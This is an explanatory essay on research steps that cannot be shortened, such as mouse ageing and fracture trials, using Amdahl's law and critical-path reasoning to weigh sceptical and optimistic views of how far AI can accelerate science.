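# Serial calendar-time constraints in experimental science, and how far AI can get around them

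## What a calendar-time constraint is

A calendar-time constraint is a research step that extra people, money or computing can't shorten, such as waiting for a mouse to age, a crop to ripen or a planet to complete its orbit. These steps matter more as AI systems take on more of the reading, coding, analysis and experimental design in science, because speeding up that work makes waiting a larger share of a project. People disagree about how much the waiting will limit AI-driven science, and part of the disagreement is about facts of how particular experiments run.

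Lifespan studies in mice are a clear case. The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has run since 2004, feeds candidate drugs to mice at three laboratories and records when the animals die. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports on six drugs given to the program's 2021 cohort of about 2,300 mice, including untreated controls. Among the controls, half of the males had died by 794 days of age and 90% by 1,069 days, compared with 870 and 1,079 days for females. Three of the drugs lengthened the median life of males by 5% to 9%, and none lengthened the lives of females. The paper came out in September 2025, about four years after the cohort began. More scientists could have tested more drugs or analysed the deaths faster, but they could not have made the mice reach old age any sooner.

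### Serial work, parallel work and the critical path

Frederick Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, complained that software managers estimated jobs in "man-months", as if men and months were interchangeable. They are interchangeable in reaping wheat, because each extra worker can take another strip of the field. Such work is parallel, meaning that its pieces can be done at the same time. Work is serial when each piece needs the result of the one before, so adding workers doesn't shorten it. Brooks wrote that bearing a child takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Popik, in *It takes nine months to make a baby*, quotes the engineer Theodore von Kármán making the same joke in 1957.

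Two jobs can contain the same amount of work but differ in how much of it can be done in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), a paper about computation, illustrates this with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computing as a single hard one, but a solver can fill in the easy blanks at the same time, whereas each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others. More processors therefore speed up only the easy puzzles.

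Real projects mix both sorts of work, and planners look for the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. According to *Ten Best Practices*, the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on project schedules, this path determines the earliest date a program can finish. In a mouse lifespan study, the path runs through breeding, ageing, death and analysis. The statistical code is not on it, because someone can write the code while the mice age. An AI system that cuts the coding from three months to an afternoon saves almost three months of labour but does not bring the finish date forward.

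Chains of experiments have a critical path too. A serial round is a cycle of experiment and result that has to finish before anyone can design the next, so two rounds of equal length take twice as long as one. Strong and colleagues report that the program had earlier tested 60 agents and found 14 that lengthened life in at least one sex. The program then put six of the 14 into later cohorts at other doses and durations, which it could do only once it knew which agents had succeeded.

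A laboratory with enough money can sometimes save a round of experiments by running every possible follow-up at once. The program has done this on a small scale. According to the University of Michigan's *Interventions Testing Program (ITP)* page, mice born in 2005 got the drug rapamycin from 20 months of age and mice born in 2006 got it from 9 months, so the second test began long before the first had a result. The cost depends on the number of possible follow-ups. Suppose a laboratory tests 60 drugs at one dose, then tests three more doses of the 14 that work. That takes two rounds and 102 treatment groups. Testing all four doses of all 60 drugs at once takes one round and 240 groups, which a rich funder might pay for. The gap is larger for drug pairs, since the 14 successes make 91 pairs and the original 60 drugs make 1,770. An AI system might save calendar time here by better predicting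 which follow-ups to drop, so that the laboratory could afford to run the rest at once.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one project takes from start to result, and throughput is the number of projects finished per year. A laboratory can greatly improve one without changing the other, though they are easy to confuse because people call both "faster science".

The mouse program is an example. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* (Zhavoronkov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 85 finished lifespan studies from the 2004 to 2020 cohorts and 31 still running from the 2021 to 2024 cohorts. (It also gives 108 as the number begun, which is less than the sum of those two figures, so the counts are approximate.) Throughput rose by about half, from about five studies per yearly cohort in the earlier period to nearly eight in the later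 one, but each study still lasts as long as its mice live.

Throughput is most of what matters to a sponsor with many unrelated drugs. It matters much less to someone who needs the result of one study to design the next, or to a patient waiting for one particular drug.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing puts a number on how much the waiting costs. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was concerned with machines that have many processors, which speed up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share. In the form now known as Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of the original time runs *S* times faster and the rest runs as before, then

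speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

As *S* grows without limit, *f*/*S* shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). The part that stays slow sets the ceiling.

A hypothetical project lasts ten years, two of which are pure waiting. AI might accelerate the work in the other eight, so *f* is 0.8.

| Speed of the other work | Years of work | Years of waiting | Total years | Overall speed-up |
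|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1× |
| 2 times faster | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7× |
| 10 times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| 100 times faster | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8× |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5× |

Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which are spent waiting. Doing the other eight years of work infinitely fast would make the whole project only five times faster. Doing it ten times faster already cuts the total to 2.8 years, and going from ten times to a hundred saves less than nine months. If the wait were halved to one year, a team working only ten times faster would finish in 1.8 years, sooner than an infinitely fast team that still had to wait two.

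Several writers have applied the law to science. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of it. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which would limit the speedup to ten times, and perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which would limit it to about 1.4 times. He admits that these shares are rough impressions and adds that the bottlenecks depend on one another, so a large enough gain in one place could change the proportions everywhere else.

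The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. Waits that overlap with work can make the true speed-up smaller than the formula gives. Suppose the ten-year project also includes a three-year durability test that runs alongside everything else. At today's pace, the test doesn't delay the project. Once the other work goes ten times faster, the main chain takes 2.8 years but the test still takes three, so the test becomes the critical path. It lowers the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 3.3 times.

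A standard reply to Amdahl's law in computing is that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem sooner. Likewise, a laboratory that prepares experiments a hundred times faster could start a hundred of them before the same two-year wait, which is a real gain in throughput.

### Four kinds of wait

The cause of a wait determines whether a researcher can shorten it by adding subjects or sites.

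Some processes, such as gestation, ageing and cell division, run at their own rate. MedUni Vienna's *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* gives cell division rates as an example of "non-compressible" time. Adding subjects makes an experiment's result more precise but doesn't make it arrive sooner. Zhavoronkov and colleagues calculate that a study of male mice needs 41 animals per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in lifespan, and 159 per group for a 10% increase. Either study needs to house the mice for up to 36 months.

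Other waits come from a lag between a cause and its visible effect. Two of the three drugs that worked in the 2021 mice, epicatechin and halofuginone, were given from seven months of age but did not change survival until after midlife. Comparing survival at one year of age would have shown no benefit, even with ten times as many mice. Early results can also mislead. In *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*, Arends, Ashbrook and colleagues (2026) followed 6,438 of the program's mice until the last died at 1,456 days, and looked for DNA variants that affect the risk of death at each age. Most of the 29 regions they found act during particular stages of life, and their effects often reverse with age. In one region, one variant raised mortality only before 900 days, and a different variant raised it after 1,000.

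Adding subjects shortens a lag only if there is a small early effect that a larger sample can detect. Starting with older subjects sometimes works better. Rapamycin begun at 20 months lengthened the lives of mice about as much as rapamycin begun at 9 months, so for that drug a researcher could skip most of a year of treatment. The mice still have to reach 20 months, but a supplier can age them in advance. Zhavoronkov and colleagues report that in March 2025 a mouse of the program's stock cost $77.70 at 16 weeks old and $206.37 at 40 weeks. The higher price covers 24 weeks of aging that has already happened, so this works only if someone began raising the mice early enough.

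Waits for events that happen by themselves, such as earthquakes or the explosions of stars, are the easiest to shorten by watching more things at once. The chance of seeing an event depends on exposure, the number of things watched multiplied by the time spent watching them. If a certain type of fault ruptures once a century on average, watching one fault for a year gives about a 1% chance of seeing a rupture, and watching a hundred gives about 63%. This requires faults that behave alike and independently, with a risk of rupture that changes little over time. It also does not help anyone who cares about one particular fault, such as the one under their city. Deaths in mice do not meet the condition about time, because the risk of death rises with age. A thousand mice watched through their first month provide about 83 mouse-years of exposure but reveal almost nothing about old age.

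Finally, some conditions vary from year to year, so a result from one year may not hold in the next. Weather is a familiar example, but laboratory mice also vary. According to the Mouse Phenome Database, which holds the program's protocol, the three sites breed each year's animals over six to eight months to keep such differences small. Still, when Zhavoronkov and colleagues compared untreated animals across the cohorts of 2004 to 2020, they found that male lifespan differed significantly both between years and between sites, while female lifespan differed only between sites. The number of males needed to detect a 10% effect ranged from 112 per group, based on the 2006 cohort, to 232, based on the 2017 cohort.

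Studying more mice in a single year gives a more precise result for that year but doesn't sample any other year. Adding sites captures differences between places, but it can substitute for adding years only to the extent that conditions vary independently between sites. A continent-wide drought, for example, affects every field plot on the continent in the same season.

### How much waiting, and whether AI can avoid it

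How much these constraints matter for AI-driven science depends partly on how much of science waits in this way. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) surveyed experts, who supplied stage-by-stage timelines for two whole projects. Running the experiments took about a third of the total time in each. If none of that third could shrink, Amdahl's law would cap both projects at roughly three times their present speed. But waiting inside the experiments accounts for at most a third, since much of running an experiment is handling and measuring, and the same paper lists reported accelerations of physical laboratory tasks ranging from 1.5 to 100 times. In the second project, a further quarter of the time went to the publication process, which is an institutional delay. Economists who include research bottlenecks in growth models also need to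 know the share of research time spent waiting, and two timelines are too few to estimate it well.

The other question is whether AI can avoid the wait. It might help researchers run a process faster than its natural rate, find an early measurement that predicts the late outcome, observe many more things at once, or use old records and simulations in place of years of new observation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a computation that is serial when done exactly may still have a parallel approximation good enough for practical use. Researchers have to find out field by field whether ageing, harvests or earthquakes allow a similar shortcut.

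## The case that waiting will set the pace

Several scientists and economists expect AI to speed up research much less than its developers hope, because it mostly shortens steps that were never the slow ones. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A research project is a chain, and some links cannot start until earlier links finish.
2. Some links take a fixed length of time.
3. AI shortens the other links.
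4. As AI improves, the fixed links therefore take up more and more of the time that remains, and the project can never be shorter than they are.

If a mouse experiment takes three weeks, and analysing the result and planning the next experiment takes another two, a team gets through about ten rounds a year. An AI system that did the analysis and planning instantly would raise that to about 17, but a better system would not raise it further because each experiment would still take three weeks. Three weeks is a fair figure for quick mouse work. According to Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, a full experimental cycle with mice can hardly take less than two to four weeks on a budget under $1,000.

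The conclusion needs three premises. The fixed links must really be fixed, they must lie on the critical path, and there must be no other question whose answer would bring the same benefit sooner. People who make the argument offer a lot of support for the first premise, less for the second and very little for the third.

### Which links are slow

The biologist Ran Blekhman wrote his 2026 essay after *Nature* published papers on two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Both generate hypotheses and interpret data, and did in hours work that would take a team weeks or months. Robin also identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Blekhman argues that reading and interpretation rarely delay a project. A grant takes 12 to 18 months to be awarded after submission, if it is awarded at all. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding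 mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no useful results until the animals have aged. Ethics approvals, data agreements between universities and peer review add months or years more.

Karthik Duraisamy, who researches turbulence, sorts the obstacles into five kinds: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. He thinks AI acts mainly on the first two and on parts of experiments and verification. He writes that some progress is "fundamentally rate-limited by the universe". He doesn't treat this limit as permanent, because better intelligence might produce tools that ease the physical obstacles in ways nobody can yet imagine.

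Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he writes that if AI multiplied the rate of good drug ideas by ten, the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs would become the limit. He told *The Economist* that as AI gets stronger, "the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" more (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). He lists energy, regulation, data and sluggish institutions among those factors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue, in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

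Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from history, writing in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that the yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, on any available measure, stayed constant or slowed. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar point about medicine on the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. She says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip, and that the number of approved treatments has stayed flat as knowledge has grown. These figures are good evidence that more papers and more knowledge don't automatically bring more progress, but they don't show that waiting is the reason. Javorsky mostly blames poor data, misdirected money and the complexity of cancer.

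Institutions cause most of the delays in these accounts. A government could hire more drug reviewers, and a funding agency could answer applicants in a month. These writers therefore give good reasons to think that AI alone won't greatly speed up science, but most of the delays they list are not evidence that natural processes will limit its speed.

### The 24-hour laboratory

Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Its platform has six modules: drug design, machine learning infrastructure, chemical synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing. Blekhman counts only drug design as AI, though a less strict count would include the machine learning infrastructure. To reach 24 hours, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance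 and kept veterinarians and animal researchers on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI.

The example supports his claim that drug design was not the slow step, since a company that already had fast design put its effort into the other steps. But it also counts against the idea that those steps can't be shortened. Capable used money, staff and planning to remove most of the delay between design and data, and AI might help other laboratories do the same planning. Blekhman would probably not object, because he concludes that institutions should change. He wants funders to answer proposals within four weeks and journals to review and publish papers within two.

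The example is also weak evidence about the slow parts of biology, because results that arrive in 24 hours can only show what a drug does to cells and mice within a day. The same laboratory would still need about a year to test a drug meant to slow a disease that takes mice a year to develop. Blekhman also relies on the company's own announcement, without timings from a conventional laboratory doing the same work.

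### Good drugs and slow trials

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, offers better evidence about waiting itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that he confuses the chance that a drug works, now about 10% for drugs entering trials, with the time a trial takes. It still takes time for patients to metabolise a drug and for side effects to appear, however confident its designers are.

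She uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to show what happens when scientists already have good candidates. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Final-stage (Phase III) osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet good candidates have not been enough to draw companies into the field, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Phase III trials have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even among people at high risk. A trial therefore typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

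This is the closest thing to a test of the waiting argument, because the field already has much of what AI is supposed to provide. But it is only one disease, and the lack of investment could also be because cheap generic drugs make a new osteoporosis drug harder to sell. For broader evidence, Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early measurements in place of survival for about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of solid tumour approvals. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

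However, the length of an osteoporosis trial depends on how long it takes for enough fractures to occur, so enrolling more people can shorten it. Following 10,000 people for three years gives 30,000 person-years, and so does following 30,000 people for one year. The larger trial would be hard to recruit for and would work only if the drug strengthened bone quickly, but much of the obstacle is money. Teslo also names cost as the main reason that investment dried up.

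### Whether the fixed links are fixed

The best case for fixed links comes from people who study whole animals over long periods. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, written by a former neuroscience doctoral student, sums up the view as "Superintelligence cannot speedrun time". It quotes Jacob Kimmel, who runs NewLimit, a company that works on ageing, as saying that nobody will be able to scale up measurements of primate lifespan "in any pragmatic way".

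Some biologists agree that experiments are slow but think they can be sped up. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's predictions about AI and medicine, McCarty writes that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Putting a piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week, partly because researchers grow copies of the DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. McCarty suggests breeding faster *E. coli*, shrinking its genome so that it copies itself sooner, or switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Doubling the growth rate of *E. coli* could save a day or two per experiment.

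Using faster-growing bacteria to copy DNA works because it doesn't matter which species does the copying. Faster growth doesn't help when the slow process is the thing under study. Researchers can't use these bacteria to learn how a drug affects ageing in monkeys, and human cells, which divide about once a day, may behave differently if forced to divide faster.

Robots have a similar limit. Semafor describes a future in which machines with dexterous hands handle mice and slice tissue, so that laboratories run around the clock and can do experiments that now take too long. That would remove nights and weekends from the gaps between steps, but it wouldn't shorten the time a mouse takes to age. Kimmel also says robots still struggle with biology research, and according to the Transformer article, machines able to handle wriggling mouse pups are years away, if not decades.

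Better drugs could shorten some trials, though, which weakens Teslo's separation of drug quality from trial speed. For a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula requires about 250 fractures if the drug cuts the fracture rate by 30%, but only about 22 if it cuts the rate by 70%. Teslo accepts that sponsors can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't think this is a general solution. There is less room for a huge improvement over an existing treatment than over a placebo, and a short trial can't reveal a side effect that takes years to appear.

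Early measurements might save much more time. In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan of the AI cancer-therapy startup Noetik says an Alzheimer's trial can take decades to reach its main result. He thinks a model might predict that result from a signal in patients' data after a few months, but adds that it isn't obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet. Researchers could test such a signal on finished trials by checking whether it would have predicted their results years earlier.

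### Whether they lie on the critical path

Blekhman and Duraisamy mostly assume this premise. They estimate each kind of work's share of a project's time or difficulty, then apply Amdahl's law. These shares don't show which steps had to wait for others. A mouse colony that takes eight months to breed delays a project by eight months only if the breeding couldn't have started sooner.

Teslo argues that AI needs data from human patients to design better drugs, because cells and animals capture human biology imperfectly. Those data come from trials, so each improvement in design has to wait for a trial to finish. The rounds of design and testing therefore have to happen one after another, and running more trials at once would give each round more data without shortening it.

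AI could still reduce the number of rounds. Mahajan says that about 95% of cancer drugs fail in testing and that he would count a fall to 70% as success. That fall would cut the average number of attempts per working drug from 20 to between three and four. If each attempt took two years and a company made them one after another, the average time to a working drug would drop from 40 years to less than seven, without any trial getting faster. Companies test many drugs in parallel, so the real saving in time would be smaller, but the same number of trials would produce six times as many working drugs.

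The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for the stages of generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They warn that slow experiments and clinical trials may hold back the gains from AI for a long time. But if the terms multiply, a tenfold gain in choosing ideas gives a tenfold gain in output even when testing doesn't improve, whereas under Amdahl's law the unimproved testing would cap the gain. The multiplicative model fits better when one well-chosen experiment can replace several badly chosen ones, and Amdahl's law fits better when every project needs the same tests however good the idea was.

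Two kinds of evidence would help to settle this. Dated records of real projects would show which steps held up the next, and whether completion times fell after the team began using AI. Experiments on AI rankings would show whether AI reduces the number of attempts. A commenter on Blekhman's essay proposed a way to do this with few extra tests, by including two or three of the AI's lower-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones in many screens and checking whether the top-ranked ones succeed more often. If they don't, generating ideas faster only makes the queue for testing longer.

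### Whether another question would do

Researchers can sometimes get the benefit of a slow experiment without doing it. The *Transformer* article describes a graduate student, a friend of the writer, who was working out the shape of one protein by freezing cells and photographing them under an electron microscope. Imaging a few proteins can take most of a doctoral student's twenties. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body, and the friend thought everything he had been working on was finished. The microscopy was no faster, but for many purposes researchers no longer had to wait for it.

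Defenders of the waiting argument answer that this shortcut depended on earlier waiting. DeepMind's system learned from a large public collection of protein structures that biologists had measured over decades. Duraisamy guesses that the data took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work. He says the same of AI weather forecasting, which relies on more than 50 years of work on simulators and sensor data. Cancer has no comparable collection, according to Transformer, and its data have to be grown "at the pace of natural aging". This reply is strong where nobody has yet recorded the outcome that matters, but weaker where the records exist and are scattered or badly organised, because AI might help to clean them up.

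Changing the question can also help when the original outcome is rare. Teslo notes that fractures depend on how often people fall as well as how strong their bones are. Falls are much more common than fractures, so a fall-prevention trial would collect its events sooner. Preventing falls would bring the same benefit only if the prevented falls included the ones that break bones.

Teslo's figures show investment moving towards diseases where trials finish quickly, which suggests that companies already switch questions. So AI could produce many more drugs in total while progress on osteoporosis and ageing stayed slow. Whether waiting would then be setting the pace depends on whose benefit matters. An investor may see a leukaemia drug as a good substitute for an osteoporosis drug, but it can't replace one for someone with fragile bones.

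Narayanan makes a related claim, that the outside world limits how fast AI itself can improve because systems must learn from mistakes in real settings. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he says it would count against his view if AI trained on games did well on messy, open-ended tasks, or if someone built convincing simulations. The simulation test also suits slow experiments, where a simulation would have to predict the results of long studies that nobody had used to build it.

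## The case that AI can compress decades of science

People who expect AI to speed up science enormously mostly accept that some experiments take a fixed time, but they dispute how much of that waiting a century of research needs. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), argues that scientists could pursue many lines of work in parallel, so that the waiting periods overlap. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, go further in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed and the time each one takes.

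### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei forecasts that once "powerful AI" exists, it will give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can order materials, direct technicians and control laboratory robots. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new methods as well as analysing data, and he says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means only a tool for analysis. Blekhman's point that reading and interpretation rarely delay a project is therefore not enough to refute the forecast.

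An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei asks in the same way what would hold back progress once intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five things:

1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take the time they take, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
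3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system.
4. People impose constraints, such as trial regulations, laws and habits.
5. Physical laws set limits that nothing can get past.

He expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he thinks it will gradually find ways around most of them, though never around physical laws. An AI that lacks data might speed up the building of a bigger accelerator, and one that has to wait for animal experiments might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

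### A fixed delay with many projects on top

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast. He thinks that experiments have a certain latency and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times, which creates a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove. This delay doesn't set a maximum rate of progress, because any number of projects can run in parallel.

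Suppose a major discovery takes four serial rounds of six months each. A hundred independent discoveries pursued at the same time would then take two years, the same as one. Ten years would allow five generations of discoveries, each building on the one before. On these numbers, a century of biology fits into a decade only if it contains no chain of more than five discoveries that each depend on the previous one. A chain of ten would take 20 years, however many AIs worked on it.

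Amodei thinks long chains of dependent discoveries matter little, because many of the big discoveries, "perhaps most", are independent. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a broad tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples include gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and mRNA vaccines. He doesn't trace which relied on which. Some clearly did depend on others, since designing an mRNA vaccine requires the virus's genetic sequence. But that chain has only two steps, and discoveries that depend on the same earlier one can still proceed in parallel. Someone could check his claim by working out what each major discovery of the past 50 years required first, then measuring the longest chain.

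The share of progress that comes from major discoveries, "more than half", also matters. If major discoveries came ten times as often while the other half of progress kept its present pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would take about nine years, but a hundred would take about 18. Amodei's upper figure of a hundred years therefore depends on his further claim that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

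### Discoveries that could have come earlier

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would make major discoveries ten times as frequent. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. The discoveries often come from small projects that nobody thought promising, and they often could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to recognise and cut up the DNA of viruses. He writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If so, the delay came from lacking an idea, which AI could supply.

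The history is less favourable to him than that summary. In 1987, researchers in Japan reported strange repeated sequences in the DNA of *E. coli* but did not know their function. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found that DNA between such repeats matched DNA from a virus. His earlier searches had failed, but the databases had since grown. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system gives bacteria immunity, and in 2012 biologists showed that they could reprogram it to cut DNA of their choice. So for much of those 25 years, a cleverer scientist could have guessed what the repeats were for but would have struggled to check. The five years after 2007 look most like a wait for an idea, but biologists spent part of that time identifying the system's components.

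The first CRISPR treatment won approval in late 2023, about 11 years after the tool appeared. Discovering the tool earlier would have brought the treatment forward, but it wouldn't have shortened those 11 years.

Amodei also mentions that mRNA vaccines were delayed for years because the scientific community wouldn't support the work. This delay was institutional. A smarter inventor might have argued for the work more persuasively, but would still have needed someone to fund the laboratory.

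A more general problem with learning from discoveries that could have come earlier is that people remember only the successes. Biology journals in 1987 contained many other odd observations, and most of them led nowhere. Suppose there were a thousand leads as strange as the repeats in *E. coli* and one of them was CRISPR. An AI that ranked it among the top ten would have saved decades, but one that could only flag all thousand as worth a look would have left laboratories with a thousand experiments to run, and the time those took would again have limited progress. The same bias affects the evidence from small, unpromising projects, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed. Repeat winners may be unusually skilled, but their first success also brings them money, students and equipment.

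Researchers could measure how much this matters by training a model only on papers published before some date and having it rank the leads that were unexplored at the time. They could then count how many later breakthroughs it ranked near the top and how many of its top-ranked leads failed. The training data would have to exclude later papers because they would reveal which leads succeeded.

### Amodei's forecast in 2026

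In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit it. He also widens his earlier forecast to a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade and treats that speed as a source of danger.

In 2024 Amodei blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to show any benefit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he is more worried that regulators will keep demanding slow tests after AI has made them unnecessary. He expects simulation or analysis to replace some steps soon, such as toxicity tests in several animal species and trials of many different doses. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a ten-year forecast leaves time for only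 one attempt, whereas in the 2024 essay he assumed about one year per drug and "a few tries". The forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on cutting the time per drug from seven or eight years to one.

Amodei's public claims have also lost some of their hedges. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, counting from now rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. In the same essay, he called for companies to improve AI more slowly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (Kalinic) reports that he went further on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". His 2024 essay had allowed that some rare cancers might persist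 and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. He was more careful again when the shares began trading on 19 November. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said that there were only early results so far and that experiments and trials would still take time.

Drug companies were sceptical of the investor video. Kalinic quotes Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, as saying that Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and that none produced a working drug on its own. That is evidence about the tools those companies had, but Amodei's forecast concerns a much more capable system. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, objected that randomised trials in people are the longest part of the process, an objection that applies to any AI.

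### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same point as Amdahl's law, using the example of a shopper who swaps a horse for a car but still spends an hour in the store. They grant that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humans wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they say the analogy exaggerates the problem, because a scientist, unlike the shopper, can use faster thinking to shorten the slow part.

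Proponents list several ways AI could speed up research. It might notice that old observations already contain the answer. It might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or combine many questions in one experiment and do the difficult analysis needed to separate the results. It might build something that does experiments faster, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug on a list, replacing a separate laboratory order for each drug. It might also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, so that nobody has to run the test.

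They also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test gives the right answer 80% of the time, a majority vote of seven is right about 97% of the time. But this works only when the tests' errors are independent. Seven tests on cells in a dish might all miss a side effect that appears only in a whole animal, and then the vote is no better than one test.

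The historical evidence offered for this case is mixed. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA, finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The project shows that people can find and remove bottlenecks, but laboratories could divide the work among machines and didn't have to wait for an organism to age. Finishing in 13 years rather than 15 is also a speed-up of only 15%.

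Space probes are a closer analogy. Engineers can't cheaply launch a second probe to fix the first, so they plan for a long time, fit in as many experiments as they can, and include instruments that scientists can redirect from Earth. This preparation doesn't get the probe to its destination any sooner, but it yields far more information from each long wait and may make a second trip unnecessary.

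Their best example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They say astronomers took eight years to test the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction that starlight would bend half as much as it really does. He finished the theory in November 1915, correcting the prediction by reasoning, without an eclipse measurement. This supports their argument better than their own account does. However, astronomers found the Mercury oddity in about 150 years of records of the planet crossing the Sun, beginning in 1697, so Einstein didn't have to wait for new data.

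Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Amodei estimates how often such shortcuts work. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker constraint than it seems.

### Whether any bottleneck is safe

One reader of Amodei's essay objected that he can't be confident that each bottleneck he names is unavoidable. The reader argued that AI systems could put many times more intellectual work into one bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any subject, and nobody knows what that much work would lead to. Amodei anticipates part of this objection. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks the extra intelligence will achieve less than people imagine because other factors will be limiting it by then.

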